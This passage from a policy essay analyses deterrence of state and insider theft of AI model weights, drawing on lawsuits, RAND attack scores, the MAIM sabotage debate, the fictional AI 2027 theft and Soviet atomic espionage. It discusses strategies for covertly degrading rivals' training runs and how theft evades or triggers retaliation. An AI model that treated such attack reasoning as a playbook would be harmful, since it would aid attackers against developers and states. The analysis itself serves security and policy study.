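Suing can also damage the accuser's reputation. OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that xAI was "hemorrhaging talent" and had sued to discourage employees from joining OpenAI, according to *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (Daily Journal, 2026). On 30 September, Judge Lin denied OpenAI's request for more than $1 million in legal fees because xAI's claims had fallen short but were not "objectively specious", according to *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating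 SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026).

In July Apple sued OpenAI as well. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, Apple accused a former engineer of keeping his work laptop after he joined OpenAI and using it to download confidential documents. OpenAI says it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". Even if OpenAI wins again, repeated accusations could make partners more careful about what they show its staff.

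### Insiders bear the risk alone

xAI's lawsuits show how differently the same alleged theft can affect a person and a company. Li lost a job offer, control of his devices and, for a time, the right to work in his field at a competitor. His lawyer also told the court that parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself in a potential criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). OpenAI lost one recruit and its legal fees.

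An organization can also spread its risk over many thefts. Suppose an intelligence agency has 100 sources, and each has a 10 per cent chance of going to prison. The agency expects to lose ten sources and keep 90, which it may consider a good result. An individual source cannot spread the risk in this way. A source who is caught bears the whole loss and gets no share of what the 90 who are not caught supply.

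An insider who is a leading engineer can often move to a competitor for a large salary and legally take their general skills with them. Stealing files would therefore gain the engineer only what the files add to that salary, and an engineer who is caught can lose the salary too. On this reasoning, well-paid engineers should rarely steal.

RAND's experts still generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. An employee may be angry with the company, believe in another country's cause, or think nobody is watching, as Ding may have done.

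### Passing the risk to someone else

Attackers can reduce their losses by getting someone else to carry out the theft. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub, including contracts, marketing material and chats in which staff complained about low pay. American prosecutors later said that i-Soon had worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries, but they charged eight i-Soon employees and only two police officers.

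This transfer of risk can be very cheap. Suppose a hacker at a contractor has a 1.5 per cent chance of arrest and would want at least $1 million to accept the likely prison sentence. The hacker would then want at least 0.015 × $1 million = $15,000 to take the risk, which the contractor could cover with its fee for one or two hacked email inboxes. The complaints about pay suggest that i-Soon's employees received little extra for the danger.

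The i-Soon leak also shows a drawback of using contractors. An agency that outsources a theft has to tell outsiders what it wants, and they may protect its secrets badly or resent their employer. The leaked files revealed targets and methods, so foreign governments could learn about them without hacking the ministries themselves.

Agencies pass even more of the risk to the insiders they recruit. Pollard spent 30 years in prison, while Rafi Eitan, who ran the Israeli unit that received his documents, later headed a state-owned chemicals company. Peter Williams also went to prison, while his Russian buyer stayed free.

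A company can do something similar without asking for stolen files, by offering a competitor's engineers generous pay, asking about their work, and leaving them to decide what to bring. Under Lin's reasoning, the company isn't liable for files a recruit took earlier unless it knowingly acquires them or someone uses them in the job. Stricter liability would give companies more reason to check what new employees bring, but it would also make them wary of hiring honest people from competitors. California law strongly protects employees' freedom to change jobs, so its courts have refused to assume that someone who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets.

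The person taking the risk may not understand it. An engineer might expect a future employer to pay for a lawyer, or a foreign agency to arrange a prisoner exchange. OpenAI's withdrawal of Li's offer shows how quickly a company can distance itself from a recruit who becomes a legal problem. A developer that explained this risk to its staff might deter some of them from theft at almost no cost.

### Willingness in RAND's feasibility scores

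RAND's feasibility scores, which run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), reflect willingness as well as ability, so an attacker with a low score may still be able to carry out the attack. For example, RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes taking over an AI developer's office. Many armies could do this, but few governments would start a war to do it.

Using these scores in the decision rule could count an attacker's caution twice. Suppose an agency has a 50 per cent chance of being willing to try bribing an employee, and a 60 per cent chance of succeeding if it tries. The combined likelihood is 30 per cent. But p in the rule is the chance of success for an attacker who goes ahead, so it should be 0.6. Using 0.3 and then subtracting the penalties would make the agency look easier to deter than it is.

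The scores also do not distinguish between attackers in the same grade. Each score describes the actor in that grade most capable of the attack, and OC3 includes criminal hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. A disgruntled employee and a criminal gang in a safe haven could therefore have the same score for a method that only one of them would risk using.

RAND used the scores to help decide which protections a developer needs, and generally recommended a protection at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the relevant attack. If experts gave a score of 1 because an attacker was unwilling, a developer might leave out a protection against something the attacker was able to do. Sanctions relief, a new safe haven or a broken truce could then make the attacker willing much faster than the developer could rebuild its security.

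## Whether deterrence survives when the stakes become decisive

A government could quickly become more willing to steal an AI model if its leaders concluded that the model would bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in capability large enough to settle a contest between states. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen.

### The argument that deterrence collapses

In the first section's invented example, penalties of $1,000 million would have stopped an agency from trying to steal weights worth $1,000 million. Now suppose the weights are worth ten times as much, or $10,000 million, while the agency's chance of success (0.3), its spending and operational losses ($20 million and $30 million) and its chance of suffering the penalties (0.25) stay the same:

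S = (0.3 × $10,000 million − $20 million − $30 million) / 0.25 = $11,800 million

The penalty needed to deter theft rises almost twelvefold. Monetary and operational losses now offset only a sixtieth of the expected gain, down from a sixth. Each additional $1 million of value requires another $1.2 million of penalties (0.3 / 0.25).

Penalties have a limit, because a government can expel only the diplomats who are present and cut off only the trade that exists. Suppose it can do at most $5,000 million of harm to the attacker. The attacker's expected costs then can't exceed $50 million + 0.25 × $5,000 million = $1,300 million, so no available penalty will deter it from trying to steal anything worth more than $1,300 million / 0.3 = $4,333 million.

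Penalties can still help to deter theft above that value. With the original penalties of $200 million, the developer would have to reduce the agency's chance of success to below 1 per cent to deter the theft of weights worth $10,000 million. With penalties of $5,000 million, below 13 per cent would be enough. Few developers could hope to keep a major state's chance of success below 1 per cent, but keeping it below 13 per cent is less far-fetched.

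A state that fears defeat may also consider what it could lose by not stealing. Suppose its leaders see a 20 per cent chance that falling behind will lead to a defeat costing $50,000 million, and they think a stolen copy would prevent it. Success is then worth another 0.2 × $50,000 million = $10,000 million to them, and the penalty needed to deter them doubles to $23,800 million. An outsider who valued the weights by what the model could earn would miss half of the leaders' expected gain. Fear of defeat also makes some penalties less of a deterrent, because leaders who expect a rival to dominate them soon will place less value on future trade with that rival.

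### Whether larger threats are believable

The victim can threaten more as the stakes rise, and Nye's comparison of West Berlin with Afghanistan suggests such threats become more believable when the victim has more to lose. But the thief must believe the victim can carry out the threat and will do so. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists both among seven conditions for successful deterrence and defines will as the resolve to act despite the costs the response imposes on the deterrer itself.

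The victim's resolve to punish the thief is especially doubtful after a theft of weights, because the thief can make more copies within hours and punishment won't get the weights back. Punishment would only improve the victim's chance of deterring the next theft, while a trade war would harm the victim immediately.

Suppose the victim threatens to end all trade, which would cost the thief $11,800 million. The thief thinks the victim is only a fifth as likely to do this as to impose a milder penalty, so q falls from 0.25 to 0.05 and the expected penalty is 0.05 × $11,800 million = $590 million. A milder penalty of $4,000 million, with q still at 0.25, would deter more because its expected cost is $1,000 million. With q at 0.05, the victim would have to threaten $59,000 million of harm to deter the theft.

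A threat of war is even harder to believe, at least between nuclear powers, because the victim would be risking its own cities over a file it still has. A government could instead raise the penalties in steps, each small enough to be credible. But the thief could use the model throughout, and might expect to be stronger by the time the severe penalties arrived.

A stolen model could also protect the thief from punishment. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that develops superintelligence before its rivals attack would be able to prevent the attack. (Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.) If so, a thief who quickly got a stolen superintelligence working might escape retaliation. This is far from certain, because the victim would still have the original and perhaps more computers to run it on.

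### Closer monitoring

Governments and developers would probably monitor a decisive model more closely than an ordinary one, but this would do little to deter theft if it only helped them identify the thief. In the example with weights worth $10,000 million and penalties of $200 million, an agency certain of being identified and penalized would still expect to gain $3,000 million and lose only $250 million. To deter the agency, monitoring also has to interrupt the theft. If it reduced the chance of success to below 2.5 per cent, the expected gain would fall below $250 million and the agency would stop.

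Developers have reasons to monitor less closely than the stakes would justify. Security measures slow research, and a developer in a race may consider the delay more dangerous than theft. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) called security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", although they also argued that these laboratories may be building something that could end the balance of power. Security may therefore not improve as fast as the models become more valuable.

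### Whether one copy is decisive

The attacker's leaders may also doubt that any single model will be decisive. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. Even then, scientists would have to validate its discoveries and factories would have to make its products, which could take years. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts view the competition as gradual and think that using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

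Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion, in which a developer's AI systems do all its research, could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They argue that governments can't base their security on the hope that it won't happen. This is a fair argument for caution, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders currently believe a recursion is near.

A stolen copy may be of limited use even if the model is decisive. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China's shortage of computing power could keep it from competing with the United States even if both had the same models. The thief would also need engineers to adapt the model to different chips, and the copy would start going out of date as soon as the developer resumed training.

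These doubts can reverse the collapse argument's conclusion by lowering the expected value of a stolen copy. Suppose the attacker's leaders think there is a 25 per cent chance that the model is decisive, and that a copy would give them 40 per cent of the benefit its developer gets. If the full benefit is worth $10,000 million, they would value the copy at 0.25 × 0.4 × $10,000 million = $1,000 million, the same as in the original example. A penalty of $1,000 million would again be enough to deter them.

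This seems to be the best of the three replies for now, because it doesn't require anyone to make an extreme threat or build perfect defences. But it could suddenly stop working. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a single, profound threshold could change how both governments see the contest. If the leaders in the example became certain that the model was decisive, the copy would be worth $4,000 million to them, and the penalty needed to deter them would rise to $4,600 million.

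### Sabotage as an alternative to theft

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will sabotage a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance rather than wait to see whether its lead proves decisive. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm everyone else. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to do so, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. They would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished, first by secretly degrading its training runs and, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to race to build superintelligence.

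*Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about deterring the race, but its ladder of possible escalation is also relevant to theft. The ladder starts with espionage, or quietly obtaining details of a rival's AI projects, and rises through covert sabotage to physical attacks. Stealing a copy of the weights damages nothing, so a government that feared a rival's lead might see theft as one of its more restrained options. Delaney points out that if China could keep stealing American weights even as AI began to improve itself rapidly, the gap between the two countries might never grow large enough for China to need sabotage.

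Preventing theft could then make violence between states more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney concludes that anyone who favours a MAIM standoff should not want developers to reach RAND's highest security level, because rivals would see less of their progress and have less chance of sabotaging them without violence. On this reasoning, developers would have to leave their models partly exposed to reassure the states most likely to steal them.

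I think this is a weak reason to leave weights unprotected. A thief that lacks computing power could barely use its copy, so having one wouldn't reassure it for long, and other thieves could obtain the stolen model. But the point does show that preventing theft and preventing war are different goals, and that policies for one may harm the other.

MAIM could also make it harder to tell whether a spy is stealing, because governments would have to watch each other's laboratories closely to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing secrets to get ahead of it. A spy who reads a developer's research messages to estimate how close it is to a breakthrough will also learn some of its algorithmic insights.

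### Criticisms of the sabotage threat

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal in a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They point out, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme, just as it would if its rivals sabotaged it, so it may as well continue and hope they don't.

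The same objection applies to a threat to destroy a stolen model. If the victim's only response to the theft of weights is to try to wipe the copy, then at worst the thief ends up roughly where it would have been without the theft, minus the resources it spent on the operation. Such a threat makes the thief less likely to benefit from the theft but does not punish it.

Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI makes a similar point about cyberattacks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, and developers can restart a sabotaged training run from an earlier saved version. Delay is a poor deterrent if the prize is world dominance, and in the war games that the essay's author had seen, sabotage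 slowed both sides but never stopped them.

A country might also misjudge when to act. It could mistake a stock of chips meant for ordinary cloud computing for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. AI Frontiers cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025, as an example. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, objects that the standoff never settles into an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing course alone.

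Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on hardening its data centres, which leaves less for research. If the state refuses inspections and carries on, its rivals learn that its intentions are hostile. They also argue that precise red lines are unnecessary, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

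Delaney put numbers on the argument:

- He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If China does expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both of those hold, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

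Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that a government planning a theft shouldn't count on sabotage to remove its need to steal or its victim's ability to respond.

RAND researchers have since proposed ways to make a rival's lead less frightening. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and make their societies and infrastructure harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours preparing to survive the transition to advanced AI over trying to win a race. A state that expected to survive a rival's lead would have less to fear from not stealing. In the earlier example, reducing the feared chance of defeat from 20 to 5 per cent would cut the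 extra value of a theft from $10,000 million to $2,500 million. But a state has to make itself resilient to get this reassurance, because it can't easily get it from its rival's preparations.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional theft in which the thieves are almost certain to be detected and steal anyway. By mid-2026 in the story, the leading American developer, OpenBrain, has defences meant to stop top criminal groups and insiders, but not major states. China's spies have been inside the company for years, some under duress because they have families in China.

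In the fictional scenario AI 2027, China waits to steal a model from OpenBrain until the company has Agent-2, which can triple the speed of its algorithmic progress. China steals it in February 2027. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. The theft shows unmistakable signs of a state operation.

The American response has three parts:

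1. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The company closes most of its external connections, but keeps fast links between the data centres used for training, because slowing them would hold back its research too much.
2. The President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese developer that received the weights. They do no serious immediate damage, because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a site cut off from outside networks.
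3. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

In the decision rule, q is close to 1 because the United States knows who did it, but S is too small. The penalty the United States is willing to impose doesn't work, and the penalties that might work would risk a war. Better attribution wouldn't have changed the outcome, though better security before the theft might have.

A stolen copy also has limits in the scenario. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, and its mix of older and less compatible chips is harder to use efficiently. The stolen model helps DeepCent's engineers fix many of these problems within a month or so, though a real thief might find the work much harder. Meanwhile, OpenBrain keeps improving Agent-2 and soon builds a successor, so the theft narrows China's disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

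In another scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China steals Agent-2's weights in an operation that is "not subtle" but succeeds. Both scenarios come from the same organisation, so they are not independent forecasts. But they show that forecasters who take seriously the idea that AI could be decisive find it plausible that a thief would accept being caught.

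### Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet theft of atomic secrets in the 1940s is the closest historical test. The atomic bomb could plausibly decide a war, and from 1945 to 1949 only the United States had it.

In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, described the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, independently passed on information about the same design, which let Moscow check one source against the other. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of components. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent, worked at plants that produced materials for the project. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one.

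The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building the atomic bomb. It didn't save more because the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and their first test came about four years after Klaus Fuchs had described the bomb to them. A state that steals a model's weights may need much less time, since it could buy the computers to run them or might already own them, but a shortage of chips could delay it as a shortage of uranium delayed the Soviets.

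The spies themselves risked prison or death. A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in 1950, and an American court sentenced Greenglass to 15. The United States executed Greenglass's sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius, in 1953. Hall and Koval never stood trial. Money wasn't the main motive for Fuchs or Hall. Hall later said he feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons, so the bomb's decisive power gave him a reason to spy.

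Moscow also had a lot to lose. During the war it relied on the United States as an ally against Germany and a source of military aid. Afterwards it faced a rival with the only atomic bombs, and some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured a preventive attack. But the United States never attacked, and by the time Britain arrested Fuchs in February 1950, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The theft's success had made a preventive attack, the most severe threat, much more dangerous to carry out.

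A low risk of detection may explain the atomic spying as much as the high stakes do, so the case may be weaker support for the collapse argument than it appears. None of the four sources was arrested before the Soviet test. British security officials had cleared Fuchs more than once, and American codebreakers helped to identify him only in 1949. They also identified Hall, but prosecutors couldn't use the decoded messages in court without revealing the codebreaking.

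If Soviet leaders thought they had a 2 per cent chance of being caught and punished, a penalty of $10,000 million would have had an expected cost of $200 million. With the other figures from the first example, they would have stolen anything worth more than ($50 million + $200 million) / 0.3 = $833 million, so they wouldn't have needed to think the bomb was decisive. Soviet intelligence also stole radar and other military technology from the United States in the same years, which suggests it was willing to take similar risks for much smaller prizes.

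Even when the stakes were decisive, the risk of losing sources seems to have interrupted Soviet theft of atomic secrets, though it didn't end it. After a Soviet cipher clerk defected in Canada in September 1945 and an American courier, Elizabeth Bentley, went to the FBI that autumn, Soviet intelligence suspended contact with many of its American sources, just as Stalin was making the bomb a top priority. Fuchs resumed spying in Britain in 1947.

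We can't tell from this case what Moscow would have done if it had expected to be caught immediately. China has strong, though not conclusive, reason to expect that in *AI 2027*. No known theft combines a decisive prize with near-certain detection and a believable, severe penalty.

### Why states do not seize weights by force

RAND lists an armed break-in and a military takeover among the ways to steal model weights. No state is publicly known to have tried either. If high stakes made every penalty irrelevant, a government that could not hack a leading developer might send soldiers to take the weights.

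Unlike a hack, a raid is almost impossible to hide. Suppose a raid has a 50 per cent chance of capturing weights worth $10,000 million, costs $100 million, and is certain to bring the maximum penalty of $5,000 million. The expected gain is $5,000 million and the expected cost is $5,100 million, so the attacker is deterred. The same penalty fails to deter the hackers in the earlier example, who face only a 25 per cent chance of it. The stakes must therefore be much higher to outweigh a certain penalty than an uncertain one.

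The likely penalty for a raid is also much larger. Sending soldiers into a nuclear power's territory could start a war that destroys the attacker. Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already normal between rivals, while physical strikes on an adversary's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. He adds that China might be especially reluctant to use long-range missiles, because the United States couldn't tell whether they carried nuclear warheads.

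States have been less restrained when the victim couldn't threaten nuclear retaliation. In 1945 Soviet and American teams both seized uranium in defeated Germany, and the Soviet haul reportedly let Moscow build its first reactor about a year sooner. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and carried off much of Iran's nuclear archive. Iran had no nuclear weapons. A developer that keeps its weights in a small country without a nuclear-armed protector could therefore face a greater risk of seizure than one that keeps them in the United States.

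A raiding party would also have to find the right machines, get past encryption and leave with the data before the developer could shut down the site or delete the files. An employee or a hacker might get the same weights far more easily. The absence of raids is therefore only partial evidence of deterrence, since attackers may not have needed force.

The Soviet Union is a better test of deterrence at decisive stakes than today's AI thieves, because its leaders plainly thought the bomb mattered and still didn't attack Los Alamos. But they had sources inside the project, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and nobody knows what they would have done without them. A modern state without such sources could also destroy the data centre, which wouldn't require escaping with the files.
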